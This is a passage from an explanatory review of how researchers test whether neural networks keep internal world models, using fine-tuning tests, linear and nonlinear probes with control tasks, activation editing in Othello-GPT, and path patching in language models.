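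*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test so that its routes did not require longer planning than the training routes. It also replaced the original networks with a narrow 48-layer one, because depth helps with tracking. When Beckmann and colleagues tested a network of that shape trained on random walks, 96.7 percent of its routes had no illegal turn and it handled 77.5 percent of detour routes. It did better than the larger network on both measures, but its compression score of 0.523 was almost the same as the larger network's, so compression cannot depend only on how often a network gets lost.

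The random-walk network's failures are therefore evidence against accurate navigation, but not against an internal map. For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the failures are evidence against a complete map, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in one and 17.1 percent in the other. Even these networks must store something about the streets, because the original shortest-route network found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips.

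### What a network learns from a few examples

A world model should also make new tasks easier. Someone who tracks the ball and learns that "red" means cup 1 or cup 3 can label any new sequence of swaps. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea. They fine-tune a network, meaning that they train it further, on a small dataset in which each state has an arbitrary label. They then examine how it labels histories that were not in the dataset, and repeat this with many sets of labels. If f is the labelling that the network learns, the two scores start from

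respecting state = P(f(x) = f(x′) | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(f(x) = f(x′) | different states)

The result is called the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to extrapolate in one way instead of another. On the published scale, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

In a simple world where an agent moves along a line of five positions, every network's preferred next move was always legal. But a transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for respecting state, no better than the 0.71 of a transformer that had seen no games before the labelled examples.

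The networks tended to give the same label to different positions with the same legal moves. This fits the arrangement Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network. They draw a more favourable conclusion from it, however, because such a grouping can exist alongside an accurate map and limit the harm from mistakes.

### Orbits without Newton

In the best-known experiment of the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as the positions of its planets and sun over time. The hidden state consists of quantities missing from the input, such as masses and velocities. The transformer predicted later positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

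They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. After fine-tuning on 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas to describe the forces the network predicted. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even include distance. A comparison system that received the true state recovered the correct law every time.

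That comparison is somewhat unfair. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, m₁, so m₁ is hard to infer from positions, whereas the comparison system received it directly. This could explain errors in the size of the force, but not why distance disappeared from the formula.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the input format. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which tokens were neighbours, and it only partly learned their order. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates, using simpler orbits around a fixed sun.

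These transformers learned different models depending on how much of the past they could use. With 100 earlier positions, a linear probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The transformer with the longer history also predicted positions better. A network can therefore fail to use Newton's laws because it has a different model, closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. Such a failure is evidence only against a Newtonian world model. However, the probes do not show which quantities the networks used.

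### Does fine-tuning measure or erase?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared linear probing with fine-tuning as ways of extracting the force. Predictions from a linear probe on the unchanged network correlated 0.91 with the true force on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. The correlation was 0.05 after they fine-tuned the whole network and 0.65 after they fine-tuned only the last layer.

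The fine-tuning data seem to be part of the cause. The star's mass varied in the pre-training data but was constant in the fine-tuning set. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance but left its encoding of mass intact.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. On simulations of exploding stars, which the original networks predicted poorly, linear probes for energy never reached a correlation of 0.2. A fully fine-tuned network reached 0.71, because the extra training had taught it the task.

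The objection is strong against the claim that the orbit network had no information about force, but weaker against the claim that Vafa and colleagues actually test, which is that the network does not extrapolate from new examples as someone using Newton's laws would. A probe is trained on the correct forces, so its success shows only that they are easy to compute from the network's activations.

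Whether a network can use new information across tasks can depend on the task used for fine-tuning. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle formed by three. The network was never given coordinates, but its activations came to resemble a world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles helped it answer all the other kinds of question about the new cities, while fine-tuning on distances helped with none of them. Both cases started with the same network and map, so a failure to transfer does not by itself show that a network has no map.

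### Acting on an object that is out of sight

An agent's movements can show what it has stored, without questions or further training. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated arena that adapts experiments from research on animals. Its main test has 900 layouts in ten levels, one of which tests object permanence and working memory. In that level, rewards such as food disappear behind other objects and the agent has to retrieve them.

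The obvious shortcut is to head for the place where the food was last visible, which is the no-change baseline for a moving agent. This works whenever the food stops just behind the edge of a wall. In a good layout, the food keeps rolling out of sight, so that reaching it requires a different turn from reaching the place where it was last visible. The tests should also include cases where the food does stop just behind the edge, because otherwise an agent could succeed by always going past the place where the food vanished. The environment includes agents that act at random, which provide a chance score when a task is too complex to calculate one. It also includes agents that follow hand-written rules, which testers can use to measure how well a shortcut scores.

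Another shortcut is for the agent to keep facing the correct location instead of holding it in memory. *Towards mental time travel* (2021) uses a room where objects jump out of boxes, up to 30 seconds pass, and the lids close. The agent then receives a reward for turning to look behind it before the task continues, so it cannot rely on keeping the right box in front of it.

Voudouris and colleagues built a larger set of object-permanence tasks in Animal-AI, called O-PIAAGETS after Piaget. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) used three of its designs, in which the object goes out of sight whatever the agent does, to test a method for inferring abilities from patterns of success. The researchers created 30 artificial agents with known abilities. "Fraudster" agents lacked object permanence but behaved in sophisticated ways that could pass for it.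 "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but were bad at something else.

As these agents show, a single success rate is hard to interpret, because an agent can store the food's position and still fail by steering badly, or succeed by following a rule without storing the position. To tell these cases apart, a tester can run the same layout with a transparent wall. If the agent also fails when it can see the food, its failure behind an opaque wall is not evidence about its memory. If it succeeds with the transparent wall but chooses the same side behind an opaque one wherever the food went, that is evidence that it has not stored a position it can act on.

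### Several questions about one small world

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, introduced AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. In one, for example, treasures are invisible until the player clicks on them, and a bar gives a noisy estimate of the distance to the nearest one. The player first explores freely, with no score, and can reset the world at any time. A test of one of three kinds follows, for a total of 129 problems:

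- In masked-frame prediction, the player sees a sequence with parts covered and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes partway through, and the player must identify when.
- In planning, the player must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Prediction and planning score 1 or 0. In change detection, an answer at the true time t*, or one step before it, scores 1 and an earlier answer scores 0. A later answer t scores

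1.377 / (1 − (t/t*)e^(−t/t*)) − 1.178

If the rule changes at step 10 and the player answers 20, the score is 0.71. The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer, so a player who notices nothing and always answers at the end still earns some credit.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all three kinds of test. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, which the researchers chose because many participants seemed to make little effort. If only five of the 20 solved a planning problem, the human score is still 1. Each model had only one attempt. The models therefore did worse than fairly successful participants, but the comparison overstates how far they were behind a typical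 one.

People also explored differently from the models. About one in eight of their distinct actions was a reset, and they tended to repeat similar moves afterwards, as someone would when checking a hypothesis. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Some models kept relying on rules they had inferred during exploration even after detecting that the test contradicted those rules.

A low score on AutumnBench can therefore come from poor exploration, failure to revise a rule, or losing track of the grid. Only the last is a failure to track the world state, and it should have been easier to avoid because the systems received their whole interaction history at every step. The scores are evidence against the systems having an accurate and usable internal model of these worlds, but a system with a partly correct one could still fail many problems.

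Even high scores on all three kinds of test would not show that a player had used one stored model for all of them. Players learn which kind of test is coming before they explore, and each problem has its own exploration phase, so a player could collect only what that test requires. A stricter version would let players explore once, without knowing which kind of test was coming, and then give them all three.

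## Decoding the world state from a network's activations

A system that kept track of a hidden object can still fail a question about it because it explored badly, misread the question or ran out of tokens. Researchers can avoid these problems by using a probe to look for the object's position in the network's activations instead of asking the system. Most of the difficulty is in working out how much of the probe's success is due to the network.

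### Building a probe

To probe a language model for the ball's position in the cup game, a researcher runs the model on, say, 2,000 games and records its activations at one layer and one token, such as the full stop after the last swap. The model itself does not change. The researcher pairs each list of activations, h, with the ball's true position, trains a classifier on 1,500 of the games and tests it on the other 500. A linear probe computes

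p = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights for each cup. Multiplying a row by h and adding that cup's constant from b gives the cup's score, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. With 4,096 activations, A and b contain 3 × 4,096 + 3 = 12,291 adjustable numbers. That is enough to fit almost any labels for 1,500 games, even random ones, so only accuracy on the test games counts as evidence.

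The test games must also differ from the training games. A two-swap game with three cups has only 27 versions (three starting positions and nine pairs of swaps), so a random split would put every version in both sets, and the probe could memorise the answers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) avoided a similar problem by keeping all four matched videos of a scene on the same side of the split.

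A probe's result also depends on the label it is trained to predict. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found that linear probes on V-JEPA 2 could read a ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. Testing whether an early layer encodes motion would therefore give opposite answers for speed and direction. The choice of token also affected the result, as probes on the average of all the video patches could read direction moderately well at layers before any single patch contained enough information to do so.

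Finally, the classifier can be larger than a linear probe, commonly a small neural network with one or two hidden layers. Such a network can find information that no weighted sum of the activations would reveal, but it can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

### When the probe does the tracking

Suppose a model's activations contain only a transcript of the swaps. A large enough probe, trained on enough games, could learn to compute the ball's position from that transcript. The probe would then be highly accurate even though the model itself had never computed the position.

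Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The equivalent for a story about boxes would be to pair each object's name with a random box, whatever happened in the story.

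A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For a linear probe and a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the figures were:

linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0

small network: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The two probes were almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the network probe could also memorise nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

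Researchers also compare a trained network with an untrained one, which has the same design but random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. The accuracy scores alone would suggest that ELMo's second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But individual words were harder to identify from ELMo's activations, so the probe must have relied more on something other than word identity.

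Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because a control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, and some activations make words easier to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, which suggested that it was unselective, although other tests in the study suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal way to solve a control task is pure memorisation. This matters especially for hidden-state tests, because a probe that is bad at memorising arbitrary labels might still be good at combining swaps. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score.

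A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's chain of thought will produce the right answer. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes on them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 when the model was Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the average gap was 0.263. Probes for object locations in stories need a similar control, because most locations are still unknown in the opening sentences.

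An input-only baseline is the same probe trained on the network's input instead of its activations. Researchers should also report scores separately for facts that have changed, since unchanged and absent objects can dominate the total, as the untouched and empty beakers did in Alchemy.

### Recovering whole stories

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, November 2026) shows how much these checks matter. Liu tried to recover the location of every object after every sentence of a story. The stories come from bAbI, a set of simple artificial reasoning tasks, and involve four people, three objects and six rooms. If Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is then in the garden, although the sentence about walking doesn't mention the football.

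Liu recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, at the end of each sentence. Some decoders predicted the objects' locations directly. Others predicted where each person was and who held each object, then applied a fixed rule:

- If someone holds the object, its location is that person's location.
- If nobody holds it, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

The decoders also differed in what they carried from one sentence to the next. An independent decoder uses one activation at a time. A chain decoder chooses the sequence of states y₁, y₂, … with the highest total score:

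Σ_t u_t(y_t) + Σ_t [A(y_{t−1}, y_t) + B_t(y_{t−1}, y_t)]

Here u_t scores each possible state using the activation after sentence t. A is a fixed score for each possible change, which lets the decoder learn that people usually stay where they are. B_t adjusts that score according to the current activation, so a sentence about Mary going to the garden can favour exactly that change. (The full formula also scores the initial state.)

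The table shows results on 1,200 test stories, in percent. All but the first decoder are small neural networks that see one sentence's activation at a time:

| Decoder | Object locations | Whole stories |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, linear, independent | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct, chain with B_t | 51.5 | 1.7 |
| Through people and holders, independent | 46.2 | 0.1 |
| Through people and holders, chain with A only | 67.4 | 3.5 |
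| Through people and holders, chain with A and B_t | 98.1 | 82.8 |

The last row is weaker evidence that the language model tracks the objects than it appears, because the same decoder scored 98.5 percent when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of the current sentence. Embeddings are the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, so they contain no information about earlier sentences. The decoder can extract what just happened from each sentence and store everything else itself.

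The intermediate results fit this explanation. The independent network identified a person's location from a single activation only 50.9 percent of the time. With the chain, accuracy rose to 98.7 percent. It was 99.6 percent on sentences where the location changed and 98.5 percent where it did not, so the decoder was not simply repeating the previous location. A version that used only the sentences so far scored 97.3 percent, so looking ahead in the story does not explain the result either. Accuracy varied little across five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, ranging from 97.2 to 98.7 percent.

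The whole-story score also shows that errors clustered. A story of average length has about 47 sentences and 141 object locations. If each location had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being wrong, only about 7 percent of such stories would have no errors. In fact, 82.8 percent of all stories had none, probably because one missed event can leave an object in the wrong place for many sentences.

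The low scores for direct decoding are weak evidence that Qwen lost track of the objects. Liu looked only at activations at the ends of sentences, in one layer. The model might store the football's location at the word "football", or work it out only when asked. The comparison between direct and composed decoding is also not a clean test of either method, because the composed decoders received different training labels and a hand-written rule.

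### Probing video models layer by layer

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* trained a separate probe on each layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to distinguish possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. Accuracy was close to 50 percent until about a third of the way through the network, then jumped to between 85 and 95 percent. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

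To check whether deeper layers are better at everything, the researchers trained probes for other tasks. Accuracy did not jump in the same way for counting objects or classifying images, but it did for detecting videos with shuffled frames. The layers around the jump therefore seem to combine information over time. When the researchers blocked attention between nearby moments in those layers, accuracy fell from 78.3 to 51.9 percent on IntPhys but only from 33.7 to 30.3 percent on image classification. This helps explain how the information gets into the activations, but it does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses the information, because a probe gave the answers on both tasks.

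A ball's direction of motion becomes readable at the same depth, so the network might use direction to judge what is possible. The researchers compared the weights of the probes for direction with those of the probes for impossible events and found no more overlap than they would expect from random weights. They conclude that the network does not use direction to judge what is possible. This conclusion is too strong, because a ball that vanishes is equally impossible whether it was rolling left or right. A probe for impossible events should therefore ignore direction even if the network had used it to work out where the ball should reappear.

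### Do video generators encode more than V-JEPA?

In June 2026, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reported that linear probes judged whether videos were physically possible more accurately from the activations of video generators than from those of V-JEPA 2. The generators were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in many small steps. To get activations for an existing video, the researchers ran this process backwards, from the clean video towards noise, and recorded each layer's activations halfway through. Probes trained to judge single videos from IntPhys and InfLevel averaged 81.27 percent accuracy on the smallest version of Alibaba's Wan and 71.36 percent on the ViT-L version of V-JEPA 2.

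These figures are averages over all layers, which lowers a network's score if the information appears only partway through. If a third of a network's layers scored 50 percent and the rest scored 85 percent, the average would be 73 percent. Wan's best layer scored 88.9 percent, within the range that *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* found for V-JEPA 2 after the jump, although the two studies used different procedures. The diffusion models also had no overall lead on the harder IntPhys 2.

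Probe accuracy depends on how closely the reversed process follows the original. When the researchers used 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy for Wan fell from 82 to 57 percent, although the reconstructed video lost only a little quality.

They also probed the compressed video that the generators take as input, found chance accuracy, and concluded that the generator's transformer constructs the physical information itself. But this baseline would probably be at chance on IntPhys whatever the compressed video contained. The possible and impossible videos in each set have the same frames in different combinations. If the researchers averaged the compressed frames before probing, as they did with the activations, any linear probe would give the possible and impossible videos almost the same average score. Even an untrained network could remove this limitation by mixing frames nonlinearly, so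 an untrained transformer would be a more informative baseline.

Punzo and colleagues show that the ranking of models can depend on the probe. They compared linear probes and small networks, which received the average of all the activations in a layer, with probes that used attention to compare different moments. One test used matched pairs adapted from Minimal Video Pairs, a set of physics questions about similar videos. A pair counted as correct only if the probe judged both videos correctly, so guessing would score about 25 percent. On IntPhys 2, both possible videos in a set had to score higher than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance 17 percent of the time. The table shows the best layer's score for three of the six models, in percent:

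| Model | Pairs, linear | Pairs, small network | Pairs, attention | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| VideoMAE | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 | 31.4 | 73.9 |
| LTX-Video | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 |

LTX-Video, a diffusion model, has the highest score of the three with linear probes and the lowest with attention probes. The IntPhys 2 test set has only 51 scenes, so small differences there mean little, but the pairs test has 989 pairs. A linear probe measures how easy information is to extract, and it seems to miss a lot of the information in V-JEPA's activations. Once a probe uses attention, making it larger may matter less. In the video classification tests of *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a four-layer attention probe beat a one-layer probe by only 1.0 to 1.4 points on average.

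The attention probe's high scores again raise the possibility that the probe is working out the answer itself, rather than reading it from the network's activations. When Punzo and colleagues retrained the probe with random labels, V-JEPA's score on the pairs fell from 95 to 10 percent. Hewitt and Liang's control is different because its random tags follow a fixed rule that a probe can learn and apply to new sentences. Punzo and colleagues shuffled the labels separately within each pair, which leaves no rule to learn, so even a probe that could work out all the physics by itself would fail on new videos. Their control helps rule out errors in the testing procedure, but it doesn't measure how much the probe contributes.

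Shuffling the frames of the videos lowered V-JEPA's attention score on the pairs by 23 points, and repeating a single frame lowered it by 84. On IntPhys 2, shuffling did not change V-JEPA 2.1's score of 61 percent. That score may therefore depend on cues that are present in any frame order, whereas tracking a hidden object requires knowing what happened before and after it disappeared.

### Information that does not reach the output

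If a probe passes these checks on new scenarios, the activations contain information about the world state in a form that a classifier of that size can extract. The network's later layers may still ignore it. Suppose one activation, h₂, stores the ball's position, but the next layer computes only

1 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

A probe with weights of 0 and 1 would read the position perfectly, but changing h₂ would not change the answer. Real networks have thousands of activations and many later layers, and a probe can also rely on a combination of activations that those layers do not use.

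Information can also affect one part of a system and not another. Xie and Alanwar found that the activations of V-JEPA 2's encoder reveal a hidden ball that is largely missing from its predictor's output. Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, trained a small classifier on a video generator's activations to recognise physically plausible videos. They then started several videos at once and used the classifier to drop the weaker ones before they were finished. For one generator, this worked as well as completing four videos and choosing the best, and took 37 percent less time. The activations contained information that could improve the results, but the generator did not make this selection itself.

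*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) tested whether a language model trained on Alchemy stories used the state that Li, Nye and Andreas had read with their probe. Toshniwal gave the model 100 stories, each with 100 possible next instructions, only some of which were valid, meaning they could be carried out given what was in the beakers. The model's top choice was valid 48 percent of the time, compared with about 46 percent for a random choice.

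The model may have had the information and not used it, or it may have had little information to use. Kim and Schuster showed that the probe almost never succeeded on beakers that required tracking, which supports the second explanation. When Toshniwal also trained the model to write out the contents of the beakers, it got 92.2 percent of them right and chose a valid instruction 70 percent of the time.

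The layer where a fact is easiest to read also need not be the one that most affects the output. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* added noise to one layer of Wan at a time while it generated videos, then used probes to measure how much less plausible the results looked. The noise did the most damage at around the fourth of 30 layers, whereas plausibility was easiest to read from about the 22nd. These findings are compatible because damage to an early layer can disrupt every layer after it. But the noise disturbed everything in a layer at once, so the experiment cannot show whether the generator used the plausibility information in particular.

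## Editing the stored state and watching the output change

Editing a network's activations can test whether the network uses a fact that a probe reads from them. Suppose a tester edits the activations until the probe reads cup 1 instead of cup 3. If the network still answers "cup 3", its answer probably did not depend on what the probe was reading. If it now answers "cup 1", it may have computed the answer from the edited position, but the edit may also have directly raised the probability of the words "cup 1".

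A better test is to edit one fact and check another that follows from it, such as which cups are empty. Board games suit this kind of test because changing the colour of one disc changes which other squares are legal moves, and the rules determine exactly how.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but a list of moves gives only the squares where players placed discs.

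In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves. Its input did not include the board or the rules, only moves written as tokens, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can choose. A version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves made an illegal top prediction 0.01 percent of the time, and a version trained on about 112,000 tournament games did so 5.17 percent of the time. The rate for an untrained network was 93.29 percent. To test for memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. A network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

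The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. On the network trained on random games, linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 percent for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, but about 25 percent of the time on the untrained network. These probes could not work out the board by themselves, so training the network must have made the board easier to read.

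### Changing one disc

To edit a square, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations x in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the step size. They edited only the activations at the last move. They started after the fourth layer and repeated the edit after every later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information.

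The score compares the N legal moves on the new board with the network's top N predictions. It counts illegal moves among the predictions plus legal moves missing from them. The lists have the same length, so the two counts are always equal, and a score of 0.12 means an average of 0.06 wrong moves per board. Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the new board. This form of the no-change baseline is low because most legal moves are the same on both boards.

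After the edit, the average number of errors fell to 0.12. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can reach, and the average there fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had only memorized familiar positions and their legal moves would have had no stored moves for these boards.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler encoding by labelling discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for black and white. If the network stores "mine", the same activations mean black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for black uses the same weights on every turn, so it cannot adjust when the meaning switches.

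The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. Their results, with the earlier ones for comparison, were:

| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors after edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, Li and colleagues' method | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
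| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edits by adding a direction, second half of game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Cancel the signal that a disc has just changed colour | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Erasing a disc worked best, but it is the weakest evidence of tracking. A square that someone has played never becomes empty again, so the network can find the empty squares by checking which ones are missing from the list of moves. A probe could identify the empty squares with 98.9 percent accuracy after the first layer's attention step. The colour edits are better evidence because a disc's colour depends on later moves.

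Nanda and colleagues also found that the network cannot rely only on the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This happened more often as the game went on, even when the researchers checked only for the squares that made the moves legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. But board edits still worked in the second half of the game, so the network seems to use both the board and some other method.

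### An algorithm or a collection of rules

The edits do not show how the network works out the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that the network uses many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. One rule applies when a player has just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then shifts its stored state towards B4, C4 and D4 belonging to that player. The rule ignores the colours of B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The researchers could not rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm.

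They also found local rules in how the network chooses moves. Single neurons detected 90.6 percent of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal, each with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses) above 0.9. "Heuristic" may be the wrong word for these rules, because a move is legal exactly when at least one of its patterns is present, so a network that detected all 1,036 would apply the rule perfectly. A commenter on the post made a similar point, that any algorithm running in parallel can look like a mass of unrelated local checks.

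The objection is stronger when applied to how the network computes the board. The edits on unreachable boards write the new board directly into the activations, so they test only the step from board to moves. The network's rules for computing the board could still fail on unusual games.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested the local rules by switching neurons off. Short decision trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well (R² above 0.7). The researchers then disabled the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move that pattern made legal. On squares away from the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of cases, compared with only 8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but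 in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability without them, so other mechanisms must contribute.

Later work suggests that the stored board is more structured than a list of unrelated facts. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) rebuilt the separate probes for all the squares from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a shared rule for combining them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

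In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one pair, trapped discs changed colour in the standard game but disappeared in the variant. Editing the network's stored board in one game with directions found in the other worked almost as well as using that game's own directions. In another pair, the rules were the same but the tokens for the squares were scrambled. The two board codes had a similarity of only 0.03, which rose to 0.98 when the researchers rotated one to match the other. Rotating random directions gave 0.68. The networks therefore seem to have learned a board code that does not depend on the names of the squares, and that one network can use under different rules.

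Othello-GPT still gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total rose during the game and reached 7.1 percent at move 58. This is compatible with the error rate of 0.01 percent, which counts only cases where the top prediction was illegal. They could also tell legal moves from illegal ones with linear probes, but they left editing those signals to future work, so it isn't known whether the network uses them.

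### Finding a box's contents when the question arrives

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. Tang and colleagues asked whether general language models store a similar record in the boxes task, where the text ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the".

One set of linear probes, trained on the activations at that final "the", predicted which box each object was in. A second set, trained on the same activations, predicted only whether each object was in the box that the question named. For objects mentioned in the story, the first set was right less than 30 percent of the time in Code Llama 13B, and the second was right nearly 90 percent of the time. Chance was about 12 percent for the first set and 50 percent for the second, so the scores corrected for chance are at most 0.2 and about 0.8. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern.

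By the final word, the model has already processed the question and may have discarded information about the other boxes. So Tang and colleagues also probed the box number in each operation, such as the "1" in "put the watch into Box 1". If the model updated its record as it read each operation, the box's new contents should have been readable there. In Code Llama, the probes identified only 29 percent of the objects in the box, and only 13 percent of the objects they predicted were actually there. At the final "the", those figures were 63 and 57 percent. But the researchers probed only the last layer at the earlier positions, so other layers may have held more of this information.

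Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once the question specifies the box. If the model had instead worked through the operations in order, one layer after another, the box's contents after the first operation should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents. They were not, even in stories that the model answered correctly.

One reason for caution is that the models were often wrong with the prompts used for probing. Code Llama named the exact contents of non-empty boxes 2 to 29 percent of the time, depending on how many operations had affected the box. Llama scored 26 to 56 percent, but 57 to 91 percent when the prompt included two worked examples. A model that succeeds more often, or the same model with a better prompt, might store a fuller record.

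### Following the information by path patching

To find out which parts of a model produce the answer, Tang and colleagues used path patching. It tests attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The steps are:

1. Run the model on a story and record the probability of the right object.
2. Run it on a story with the same structure but different objects, and save the output of every head.
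3. Run the original story again, replacing one head's output with the saved version, but only where it feeds into a chosen later part of the model.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right object changes.

A large drop means the answer depends on what this head passes along this route. The researchers start with heads that affect the output directly, then find the heads that feed into those, and continue back towards the beginning of the story.

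In Code Llama, this led to four groups of attention heads, which information flows through in sequence. The first connects an object to its box number. The second links the box number in the question to its earlier mention. The third passes the object's position in the text to the final word, and the fourth uses that position to find the object and raise its probability.

The last group receives an object's position rather than its name. To show this, the researchers took activations at the final word of a story with different objects and a different order of statements, and transplanted them into the model as it processed its own story. The model then named the objects at the transplanted positions in its own story. A position is useful only while the story's text remains available, because the model needs the text to look up the object.

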